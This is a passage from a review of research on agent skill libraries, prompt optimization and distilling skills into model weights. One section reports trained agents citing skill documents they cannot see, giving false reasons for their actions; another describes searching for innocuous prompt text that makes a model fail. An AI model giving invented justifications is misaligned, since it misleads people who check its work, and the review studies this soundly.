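where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference in score between the new version and the old one. In the SkillOpt run on MATH-500 with DeepSeek, n was 50, k was 20 and σ was 0.24, so luck could account for about 8 points. The accepted edits raised the validation score by 6 points, and on new problems the gain was only 0.4. SkillOpt did worse with Qwen on HotpotQA, where the validation score rose from 62.0 to 77.6 but the score on new questions fell by 3.2. The formula is only a rough guide, since successive edits resemble one another, but it does show why a gate with a few dozen tasks gives weak protection.

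Better prompts don't always improve reasoning, either. Giummarra and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's gain in mathematics mainly to answers that were complete and in the required format, though Qwen did solve more problems correctly. An experiment in *GEPA* shows how much formatting can matter. The researchers had the program, which normally improves prompts, search for harmless-looking text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. Adding trivia about honey and dolphins to the prompt cut the model's score on AIME from 76% to 10%, mostly because it printed the answer placeholder instead of the answer.

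### Short prompts or long playbooks

Agrawal and colleagues list short prompts as one of GEPA's advantages, but in *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need the details that short prompts leave out. Their method, ACE, builds a "playbook" of separate entries, each containing a strategy, a fact or a common mistake. It also counts how often each entry helps or misleads. One copy of the model attempts the tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook.

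Adding entries to an agent's notes instead of rewriting them all avoids a problem the researchers call context collapse. When they had a model rewrite all of its notes after each task, the notes grew to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy reached 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA raised it to 46.4. The same model did all three jobs, so the gain didn't come from a stronger teacher. ACE did nearly as well (57.2) without the correct answers, because the agent could tell from running its code whether something had failed. Labelling financial documents gave no such signal, and accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its playbook during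 the test without the correct answers. So keeping more detail seems to work when the agent can check its lessons, but can do harm otherwise.

Detail can also tie a prompt to the tasks it came from. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimized a prompt on two successive batches of command-line tasks, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The added lines were named lessons for individual tasks, some with details apparently copied from the first batch, and they led to negative transfer, where learning from some tasks hurts performance on others. This is partly due to GEPA's design, since by default it instructs the reflecting model to include all "niche and domain specific factual information" because the agent may not be able to find it later.

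### Loading instructions only when needed

A long playbook takes up room in the context on every task, even when most of it is irrelevant. The Agent Skills format, which Anthropic published as an open standard in December 2025, avoids this by loading each skill in stages. According to the Agent Skills *Specification*, a skill's folder has an instruction file, SKILL.md, that opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by free-form instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

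Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains the stages using a skill for PDF files. If a user asks the agent to fill in a PDF form, the agent sees from the description already in its context that the skill is relevant, and opens SKILL.md. That file mentions a separate guide to forms, which the agent opens only because this task needs it. The skill also includes a Python script that lists the fields in a form. The agent can run it and read the list without loading the code or the PDF into its context.

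A skill's name and description take about 100 tokens, and the Agent Skills specification recommends keeping its instructions under 5,000. An agent with 200 skills would therefore start with about 20,000 tokens of descriptions, whereas loading all the instructions could take up to a million. Anthropic describes the amount of material a skill can hold as "effectively unbounded", which is fair for a single folder. But the list of descriptions grows with each new skill, and the agent has little else to go on when choosing one. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, because it doesn't make clear when an agent should use the skill.

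### Turning failures into skill documents

*EvoSkill* describes a way to produce these folders automatically. An agent, Claude Code running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, attempts a batch of training questions. A second agent reviews the failures alongside the correct answers, the existing skills and a log of earlier proposals, then suggests a new skill or a change to an old one. A third agent writes the folder. EvoSkill scores the result on validation questions and keeps it if it beats the weakest saved version.

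The researchers tested EvoSkill on OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about some 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. The agent answered 60.6% of the test questions correctly without skills and 65.8% with the skills from the best single run. Combining skills from several runs brought the score to 67.9%. One of the new skills makes the agent check each number it takes from a table, because it had been reading neighbouring cells by mistake. Another uses a Python script to adjust prices for inflation and fit a trend line.

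As with Voyager's programs, a person can read these files and find mistakes. The comments in the inflation script give a sample slope of 44.00, but the two sample values, 100 and 109.44, have a slope of 9.44. The wrong figure may be left over from a training question. The code calculates the slope correctly.

On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, EvoSkill raised accuracy from 26.6% to 38.7%. It wrote a skill that requires the agent to consider every reasonable meaning of an ambiguous term, check at least three independent sources, and try at least three phrasings before reporting that it can't find something. The researchers then gave the same skill, unedited, to an agent on another search benchmark, BrowseComp, and accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, about seven more correct answers out of 128.

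These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. The researchers ran each OfficeQA configuration only once, and the validation set had just 17 questions, so one lucky answer was worth almost six points. The gains on separate test questions are better evidence than the gate's measurements. The search skill makes the agent more persistent but contains no facts that Opus 4.5 lacked. Some of the gain may come from the extra searching, which the user pays for on every question.

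### Skills for managing context

An agent can also learn from written instructions how to handle its own context. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) copied a model's context into a file that the model can edit with ordinary commands. Whatever the model deletes from the file disappears from its context on the next step. In a test called KV Store, the agent receives batches of 100 labels, each paired with 24 random words, and later has to reproduce the words for particular labels exactly. The full input can be many times larger than the context, so the agent needs to copy each batch to another file, delete it from the context, and search that file to answer questions.

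The agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B and started with no advice on how to do this. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5.1 read records of the agent's successes and failures and wrote new versions of a skill document, in a loop modelled on GEPA. Accuracy on KV Store rose from 22.3% to 83.8% on the development tasks, which the researchers used to choose the best skill. On separate test tasks it rose from 38.3% to 74.2%, a smaller gain but still very large for a change of text. On the development tasks for another benchmark, which asked questions about long system logs, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%.

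The tests are artificial by design, so that an agent needs hardly any reasoning or outside knowledge to pass them. This favours written instructions, because a model that can already edit and search files only needs to be told when to do so. The advice also came from a better model than the one using it. When Opus 5 wrote skills for itself, its accuracy on the four tests was already between 94% and 100% without them, and much of the benefit was lower cost.

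Shao and colleagues don't treat written skills as a substitute for training. They also used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to manage its context, which raised its accuracy on a research benchmark from 28.8% to 42.5%. They suggest that developers could work out procedures like these outside the model first and later train them into the weights.

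## The case for putting skills into the weights

Some researchers go further than Shao and colleagues and think a skill isn't secure, or even learned, until a developer has trained it into the model. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare an agent's files to a diary. A lesson recorded in a diary helps only when the writer opens it at the right page, whereas a lesson the writer has absorbed is available everywhere. Xu and colleagues accept that the model and its files together can improve a great deal, but argue that without the right file in its context, the model is no better than before.

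### How a saved skill can fail to help

A saved skill is useful only if the agent notices that it needs one, picks the right one and has room to read it. Agents often fail to notice. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3.35 million records of real agent sessions and found that the agent loaded a skill and then carried on working in only 3.2% of them. Many of the other sessions may not have needed a skill, so this figure doesn't show how often agents missed one. A more informative test put other models at 228 points where a recorded agent had loaded a skill that depended on something outside the model, such as a private interface. Qwen3-8B called a skill half the time, and a 72B model did so 65% of the time.

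Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which concerns new combinations of familiar ideas. Suppose a field has k basic concepts and each task combines two of them, so there are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. The agent has stored n solved pairs and gets those right. On the rest, the frozen model studies the stored examples and gets at most a fraction a right. Its overall accuracy is then at most

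n/N + (1 − n/N)a.

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 0.6 and the agent needs to be right 90% of the time, it must store at least 3,713 of them. Training might need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the underlying rule is, and a simple rule can cover thousands of pairs.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about a. If the model can read the rule in a file and apply it, a is close to 1 and the argument no longer favours training, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Most skills state rules instead of listing solved cases. The theorem therefore matters most for rules that nobody has managed to write down, or that the model can't follow from a description.

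### How training absorbs a skill

Internalization, as researchers call training a skill into the weights, usually relies on context distillation. Snell and colleagues had the student copy its teacher's answers, but Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have it learn from its own attempts instead. The student attempts a task x without the skill f and produces a text y. The teacher, typically a frozen copy of the same model, reads the skill, the task and everything the student has written so far. At each position t, it computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the loss

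L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ D( π_θ(· | x, hₜ) ‖ π_T(· | f, x, hₜ) ) ],

where hₜ is what the student wrote before position t, |y| is the length of the attempt in tokens, π_T is the teacher, and E is an average over tasks and attempts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v)/q(v) ),

which adds up over every possible next token v. It is zero when student and teacher agree exactly, and large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

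Suppose the student is writing a parser for the weather station and has to choose a byte order. It gives "low byte first" a probability of 0.3 and "high byte first" 0.7. The teacher, which has the skill file in its context, gives "low byte first" 0.95. The divergence at this position is about 1.50. If training raises the student's probability to 0.9, the divergence falls to 0.02, and the student usually makes the right choice without the file.

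A student trained only to copy its teacher's transcripts isn't trained on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. When the student writes the attempts, the teacher's corrections cover those situations. The teacher also gives some guidance on every token, while GRPO gives a single score per attempt.

Ye and colleagues tested this on lessons that models had written from their own attempts at mathematics problems and text games. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4B model solved 9.4% of the games unaided and 48.4% with the lessons in its context. After distillation, it solved 53.9% without them. On mathematics, an 8B model scored 75.0 unaided, 79.0 with the lessons and 80.9 after distillation. The comparisons are fair in one important respect, since the frozen model still had the lessons in its context. But the lead on Sokoban is only seven games out of 128, and the distilled model had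 also been trained on thousands of attempts at the same kind of task.

A finding by Ye and colleagues about small models may be more important. Lessons written by a larger model made the small models worse when placed in their context, but the small models improved when they learned from a larger teacher that had read the lessons. A file helps only a model that can use it, and training can sometimes get around that limit. Training doesn't always work, though. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), retrieved memories raised an agent's success rate by 34 points, while distilling the same memories into the weights left the rate near the baseline.

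### Three ways to train skills into an agent

*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses no teacher and gradually removes the skills during reinforcement learning. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent starts training with up to six skill files in its context. It has at most three in the second stage and none in the last, when it can earn rewards only through what it can do unaided. Every ten training steps, the program tests the agent with and without the skills, drops the files that no longer help and keeps the most useful of the rest.

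A 3B model trained this way succeeded on 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without any skills, compared with 78.2% for a similar model that never had them. The gradual withdrawal was essential. When Lu and colleagues kept all the skill files in place throughout training, removing them for the test lowered the agent's success rate by more than 12 points. Training with a skill in context can evidently teach a model to rely on the skill instead of absorbing it.

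SKILL0 also used fewer than 500 tokens of context per step, but largely because it compresses the agent's history into an image. The similar model without skills used just as few tokens on ALFWorld. A test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, is a better measure of what internalization saved. With the skills put back in its context, the 3B agent used 940 tokens per step and succeeded on 64.1% of tasks, while without them it used 490 and succeeded on 66.4%. Among 7B models, SkillRL, which kept its skill library, matched SKILL0 on ALFWorld and beat it on search questions by 47.1 to 44.4.

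He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, are more selective about what the model should absorb. Their agent first learns the basics through reinforcement learning, then writes skills based on its own successes. It attempts each task several times with the skills and several times without, and the program computes

Δ = average return with skills − average return without skills.

If Δ is positive, training makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions from the skill-guided attempts when the skills are absent, with more weight on the actions that contributed most to success. If Δ is zero or negative, the program does not use those attempts as teaching material. It distils only the agent's actions, not its written reasoning.

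On WebShop, the agent succeeded 80.5% of the time with its library and 71.9% without it. After training had moved the skills into its weights, it succeeded 81.3% of the time without the library. This is good evidence that training can recover everything a library provides, but not that weights are better, because the 0.8-point difference could easily be chance and the final agent had also trained for longer.

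SKALD, the method that Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts*, propose, combines a teacher with GRPO. When Jiang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, 63% to 68% of groups had identical scores and so gave GRPO nothing to learn from. SKALD adds a second source of guidance. The teacher reads a short card that gives a principle, when to use it and common mistakes, while the student sees only the problem. At each position, the distillation loss is

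−(1/τ) log Σᵥ q(v) p(v)^τ,

where q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. The setting τ starts at 0.8 and falls to zero during training. While τ is high, tokens that the student considers nearly impossible have little influence. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's whole distribution. This gradual start seems to matter a lot, since training without it diverged in two of three runs of a 1.7B model and all three runs of a 4B model.

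The 1.7B model scored 45.52 after GRPO alone, 46.60 after GRPO with the skill in context during training, and 50.37 after SKALD. Jiang and colleagues tested every model without the skill, so they compared ways of preparing a model to work without a library. Despite the paper's title, the results don't show that skills work better in the weights than in the prompt, because a model with its library still available might have scored higher or lower than 50.37. Jiang and colleagues limit their own conclusion in the same way.

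It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the skills. When the researchers shuffled the cards so that they no longer matched the problems, the model still scored 48.83. About two thirds of the gain over GRPO therefore didn't depend on having the right card. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training signal any teacher provides.

### Which skills should go into the weights

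*SkillCore* trains general procedures into the model and leaves skills that depend on outside information in the library. A debugging procedure is worth training in because it is useful in thousands of projects. The password rules for one company's database are better kept in the library, since they apply only there and may change next month.

The researchers took successful transcripts in which an agent had loaded a general skill, deleted the loading step and the skill's text, and trained models on the rest. They then tested the models at 348 points where an agent had originally loaded a skill, this time without providing it. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's work to the original model's 82.8% of the time for the 8B model and 62.4% for the 72B model. The 8B model did about as well on skills absent from the training data, which suggests that it had learned good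 general working habits as well as particular procedures.

After training on so many transcripts in which the agent started work without loading a skill, the 72B model called a skill in only 7.0% of the cases where it needed outside information, down from 65.4%. Adding one transcript with the loading step for every four without it brought the rate back to 65.8%, but halved the improvement in quality, from 0.45 points to 0.22 on a five-point scale. The gains reported in the abstract, 54.4% for the 8B model and 24.8% for the 72B model, come from versions trained without the added transcripts. With them, the gains were 42.8% and 7.3%.

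Another option is to keep the skills separate even after training. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, freeze the main model and train a separate LoRA add-on for each family of tasks. Since a new add-on doesn't alter the old ones, the agent can learn a new workflow without damaging an earlier one. Prompts were two to seven times shorter than those of agents that reread their instructions and history, though this saving doesn't account for training. But the agent again depends on separate files, and the harness has to load the right one for each task. The agent also needs a program that tracks its progress and writes a short summary at each step. Without that summary, success on WebShop fell by 15.6 points.

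### When training pays for itself

The break-even reasoning from the weather station example also applies to money. The figures below are illustrative. A skill of 2,000 tokens, at $2 per million tokens, costs $0.004 each time the model reads it. If training costs T, the skill has L tokens and each token costs c, training breaks even after

n = T/(Lc)

calls. A $400 training run therefore pays off after 100,000 calls. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the saving drops to $0.0004 per call and the developer needs a million calls to break even.

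Each call here is one step of the agent's work. If the skill stays in context for 20 steps per task, 100,000 calls take only 5,000 tasks, which a popular product could reach in a day. But switching models resets the count. A developer who switches every six months would need about 550 calls a day to break even at the full price, and about 5,500 with caching. Each revision of the skill could also require another training run.

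By this calculation, training is better for a stable procedure that many people use, and a file is better for almost everything else, provided both work equally well. If training also makes the agent more reliable, as it might for an agent that often forgets to open the file, it could be worth paying for much sooner.

### Models that cite skills they can't see

The simplest way to internalize a skill is to let a model work with it, keep the successful transcripts, delete the skill from them and train the model on what remains. But Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* that the transcripts often contain sentences such as "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp". Once the skill is deleted, training on these sentences rewards the model for citing something it can't see.

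Between 18% and 75% of the successful transcripts contained such references, depending on the model and task. After full training on the transcripts, models cited absent skills in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. They usually still did the task well, and did better than models trained with the skill left in the transcripts. The harm is that the agent gives a false reason for an action. Anyone checking its work might waste time looking for a guide that doesn't exist, or trust a decision because it appears to follow official instructions.

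Asking the model not to mention the skill raised the share of transcripts with unsupported references from 38.9% to 51.9% in a test on 1,000 tasks, partly because the model began to mention the instruction itself. Reinforcement learning afterwards only lowered the rate to between 69% and 86% of its earlier level. This makes sense, because the reward depended on finishing the task, not on giving an honest reason.

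A small detector that finds the offending sentences worked better. When training ignored those sentences, the rate of false references fell by 72.5% to 94.6%, with no clear loss of ability. Using a large model to check and rewrite 2,281 transcripts instead would have cost about $1,378, more than three times the training budget assumed above. Methods in which the model learns from its own attempts without the skill produced far fewer false references. In the same trials, SKILL0 produced them in 2.9% of runs, and one form of distillation combined with GRPO produced none.

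These trials also cast doubt on how much the skills contributed. On ALFWorld, a frozen 4B model with the skill in context succeeded 67.5% of the time, and SKILL0 reached 81.0% after 19 hours of training. Plain GRPO, which never used the skill, reached 92.0% in under six hours. Training on the cleaned-up transcripts before GRPO gave the best result, 96.4%, and took only slightly longer in total than GRPO alone, so the skill was most useful here in preparing the model for GRPO.

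Giving a model the text of a skill it has already been trained on can also make it perform worse. *When Context Returns* (2026) examined 14 combinations of models and tasks after distillation. In eight of them, restoring the original text lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. A developer who trains a skill into a model but forgets to remove the skill file could end up with a worse agent. Knowledge in the weights can also be hard to switch off when it doesn't fit the situation. *Prior-as-Skill* (2026) found this with models that had learned the usual order of events and then saw images that contradicted it.

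### What a change of weights can damage

Catastrophic forgetting can happen because every task shares the same weights. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on a new task and g_old the gradient on an old one. A small training step of size η on the new task changes the old task's loss to approximately

L_old(θ − ηg_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η(g_old · g_new).

If the two gradients conflict, their product is negative and the old task's loss goes up. Ordinary training on the new task doesn't prevent this, because the old task isn't part of the calculation. The model may lose an ability that the developer never thought to test. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that even harmless training data can remove a model's safety guardrails, and that LoRA doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

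Researchers disagree about how far this depends on the type of training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared two types on a 3B model learning to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, taught the new task faster but did more damage to the internal circuits behind older abilities. Reinforcement learning preserved more of those circuits but took longer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that a model must learn from its own attempts to keep learning without forgetting. In its method, the teacher is the same model with an expert demonstration in context.

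*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning has an undeservedly bad reputation. Versions of it with similar gains on the new task differed greatly in how much the model forgot. Low learning rates and small batches caused little forgetting, while aggressive settings could cause a lot. Self-distillation could also cause severe forgetting when pushed for the last bit of improvement on the new task. If this is right, careful developers can control forgetting, though they have to give up some of the new skill or spend more time on tuning.

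Ye and colleagues report encouraging results on this point. After their 8B model learned the mathematics lessons, its score on a separate test of following instructions fell only from 81.3 to 80.8, compared with 80.4 under the older method of copying the teacher's transcripts. Half a point is a small loss for one skill, but an agent that trained in a new skill every week might lose much more. We can't tell from a single round of training whether such losses add up.

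### Correcting and deleting what a model has learned

Suppose the agent was wrong about the weather station, and the station's clock actually counts from 1970. A script needs only a one-line fix, but if the agent learned the date through training, the developer has to build new examples, train again and test whether the agent still uses the old date in some contexts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that files have this advantage. They describe external stores as "reversible, auditable, and safe to deploy", and list forgetting and the difficulty of removing knowledge among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

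Deletion is harder still, and privacy law can require it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes a common failure of "unlearning", or training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The model may appear to have forgotten something until a developer compresses it by rounding each weight to fit in four bits, a routine way to save memory. The knowledge then comes back. Earlier research reported recovery of up to 83%. Unlearning often makes tiny changes to many weights, and rounding can undo them. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, for example, both values round to 0.5 at the nearest tenth. Deleting a file can leave copies in backups or logs, but a developer can search for those.

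Weights also don't reliably show what information is missing. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained a model on information about users. The model answered well about recent material, but it did worse as facts aged and couldn't detect when it had never been given a fact. A text store did better on both older facts and missing ones. The paper proposes letting the trained model answer first and then checking its answer against the stored text, so the agent still needs the text store.

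## The case that the library itself adds little

Some researchers doubt that loading a stored skill helps an agent, though people arguing over files and weights usually assume it does. An agent with a skill library typically also makes more attempts at each task, gets more feedback and carries over more text from earlier tasks. Any of these could raise its score even if the agent never reused a skill.

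Extra attempts alone can do a lot. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, and a checker can recognize a correct answer, then k independent attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a single attempt at a problem succeeds 5% of the time, at least one of six independent attempts succeeds about 26% of the time. So if a system with a library spends six times as much computation on each problem as the system it is compared with, we should expect it to solve about 26% of problems when the other system solves 5%, even if the library does nothing.

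### Looking for a lemma used twice

LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step. It starts from a problem and a proof in ordinary English. One component, the prover, splits the English proof into steps and proposes lemmas (small results that might help). It then retrieves similar lemmas from the library and writes the formal proof. Meanwhile, a second component, the evolver, proves the proposed lemmas and reworks old ones into more useful forms. Isabelle rejects anything false, so this library has a much stricter check than Voyager's critic. LEGO-Prover reported the best results of the time on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and credited much of this to the growing library.

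Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the logs that LEGO-Prover's designers had released. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them reached the prompts behind successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. The researchers also gave each problem its own private library, so nothing could pass from one problem to another. On a small set of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original.

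Word-for-word copying may be too strict a test, since programmers often adapt old code instead of calling it. LEGO-Prover's designers had said that many of its skills were useful mainly as reference examples. In a follow-up, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, therefore measured both kinds of reuse. Direct reuse means that a lemma, or more generously its name, appears in the proofs of at least two problems. Soft reuse means that two proofs contain edited versions of it. To measure this, let N be the number of words and symbols in the lemma, and let d be the smallest number of them that would have to be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear in the proof in order, with any other text in between. The similarity is

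1 − d/N.

If a lemma has 20 words and symbols and 14 turn up in the proof in the same order, the similarity is 70%.

Any two Isabelle proofs share some vocabulary, so the researchers compared these scores with those of lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved. The retrieved lemmas were more likely to closely resemble some proof, which suggests that the prover drew on them. But they were no more likely than the others to resemble the proofs of two different problems.

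Direct counts also show little reuse of lemmas across problems. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover produced 189 successful proofs over three runs. Thirteen contained a retrieved lemma word for word and 47 contained the name of one, but no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of more than one problem. One lemma's name did, in a faulty step that an automatic repair routine replaced before the proof passed. So LEGO-Prover seems to break a problem into pieces and use them once, which may well help with that problem, but a library is meant to supply lemmas that can be reused on other problems.

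### The same comparison at equal cost

The baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, turns the English proof directly into a formal one. LEGO-Prover's designers gave both systems the same number of attempts, without counting the evolver's work or the prover's extra steps. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as a baseline attempt, or 14 times with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

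| Model | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (full test set) | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o (20% of the test set) | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini (10% of the test set) | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover did worse than the baseline even with six times the budget. With the other two models, its lead disappeared at equal cost. The o3-mini sample had only about 24 problems, so the original lead there was two problems.

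To match the baseline's cost, the researchers stopped LEGO-Prover after 17, 9 and 4 attempts per problem. A library might need more attempts than that to become useful, so they also let the baseline run until it had spent about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. The baseline stayed well ahead with GPT-4o-mini and roughly level with GPT-4o. They couldn't afford the same test with o3-mini.

A better objection to equal-compute comparisons is that a library, like a training run, must be used repeatedly to make up for the compute it took to create, and a benchmark with a few hundred problems may end before then. This doesn't help LEGO-Prover, because its library isn't reused, but it does matter for agents whose tasks keep recurring.

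### TroVE and the missing attempts

TroVE answers mathematics questions by writing 15 Python programs for each one. Five ignore the library, five try to create a helper function to add to it, and five try to import an existing function. TroVE then picks the most common answer. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it in 2024 on 3,201 questions from the MATH benchmark, its final libraries held 15 functions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a perfect-square check and a prime check, for a total of three times. When the researchers removed the import mode but still allowed 15 attempts per question, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

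*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of TroVE's reported advantage to extra attempts at each question. TroVE's designers had reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for the same model without a library, but the model without a library had probably made only one attempt per question. With 15 attempts, it reached 24%. TroVE scored 22% when the researchers reran it, and 25% after they fixed an error in how it counted votes. The one-point lead wasn't statistically significant.

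The 2024 study suggests that MATH may offer little to reuse, because its questions are so varied and Python's standard libraries already cover the common parts. If so, even a good library couldn't help much on that benchmark, which limits what we can conclude from this evidence.

### Newer models and more repetitive tasks

The models tested are also old. TroVE used a seven-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, and the newest model in the LEGO-Prover experiments dates from January 2025. Today's models are far better at programming and might write skills more worth keeping.

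Better models haven't removed the need for equal-cost comparisons, though. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested agents on 216 competitive programming problems and found that sampling many independent answers gave better accuracy than the agents for the same money. This suggests that independent sampling is still a hard baseline to beat on self-contained problems, but it isn't evidence against skill libraries, because these agents didn't have one.

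Recent libraries do much better than LEGO-Prover's on tasks that resemble one another. *SkillDroid* (2026) describes an agent that compiles finished tasks into skills and replays them when a similar instruction comes up. The agent made 9.2 model calls per task in the first phase and 4.2 in the last, when 84% of rounds replayed a skill. The version without a library stayed at around 11 to 13 calls. Here the library saved computation, so a comparison that gave both versions the same amount of computation would favour it.

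The best evidence against the sceptics comes from robotics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, had frozen language models write control programs for simulated robots, with a fixed amount of time for each task. They compared an agent that inherited a library from its earlier tasks (score L), an agent that started each task with nothing (V), and the best of three short attempts that shared the same total time (B). They could then split the library agent's lead over repeated attempts into two parts:

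L − B = (V − B) + (L − V).

The first bracket is the benefit of one long session over three short ones, and only the second is due to the library. Across 25 combinations of model and task family, the library added an average of 12.0 points where the model already succeeded 30% to 80% of the time. It added only 0.9 points above that range, where models had little left to gain, and 3.0 below it, where they rarely reused what they had saved.

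In one task, the model Kimi-k3 had to make a robot put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, its program turned the gripper the wrong way, the fingers landed on top of the banana, and all ten test runs failed. With the library, the program called a skill from an earlier banana task, which finds the banana's long axis and pinches across it. All ten runs succeeded. On RoboLab, the hardest task family, the library raised Kimi-k3's score from 30.1% to 51.9%.

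So libraries can add more than extra attempts do. On SpreadsheetBench, too, extra sampling could not match the gain from skills. But the sceptics are right that the benefit is far from guaranteed. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library and 42.4% with its own. Voyager's library made little difference to its success rate in a new world, partly because the version without one already succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts.

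### Skills compared with plain history

An equal-cost test still can't show whether the agent benefited from its skills or just from remembering earlier tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five domains: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks run from easy to hard, and earlier ones are meant to help with later ones. In finance, an agent starts by finding a cash balance in a table and eventually writes a program that calculates a company's cost of capital.

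After each task, the agent receives its score and feedback, then creates or revises skills for the next task. Across three models, agents that worked through the sequence this way did better than agents that started every task afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain. That comparison has the usual problem, since the first group also kept its history and feedback. Guan and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which the agent kept both but couldn't write skills. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on law, finance and healthcare. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were:

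| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Each task independent | 0.469 |
| History and feedback kept, no skills written | 0.585 |
| History and feedback kept, skill library maintained | 0.582 |

Remembering earlier tasks helped a lot, but turning them into a library of skills added nothing on average, even though the agents spent extra steps writing and revising it.

The results differed by type of task, which the average doesn't show. When the answer had to match exactly, skills beat plain history in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. On tasks that a program checked, skills matched or beat plain history in five of six. Plain history won five of six on open-ended answers, which a language model graded against a list of criteria. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent follow a fixed procedure or format but can tie it too closely to earlier solutions when a question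 is open-ended. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Judging by the reported scores, the advantage on exact answers was about seven more correct out of 158, and in finance it was a single question for each model.

A bigger library wasn't a sign of better learning. Across all five domains, the much weaker GPT-4o wrote 384 skills and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, but GPT-4o used its skills less often. Another model rated the quality of the skills, and the average was 5.68 for GPT-4o and 7.94 for GPT-5.3-Codex. One of GPT-4o's skills filters trading data by date, which any of these models could do without help. One of GPT-5.3-Codex's skills deals with the easy mistake of reporting only cash from a financial table when the question is about cash and short-term investments together. GPT-4o apparently kept writing a new skill for each task instead of merging related lessons.

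### Transcripts are files too

This experiment is evidence against distilling experience into skills, but not against keeping experience outside the model's weights. In Guan and colleagues' harness, the saved history is an ordinary file that the agent reads to learn about earlier tasks. A frozen model with that kind of record rose from 0.469 to 0.585.

Other recent experiments have similar results. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems with a hidden structure to discover, such as 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names. They measured how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

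gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

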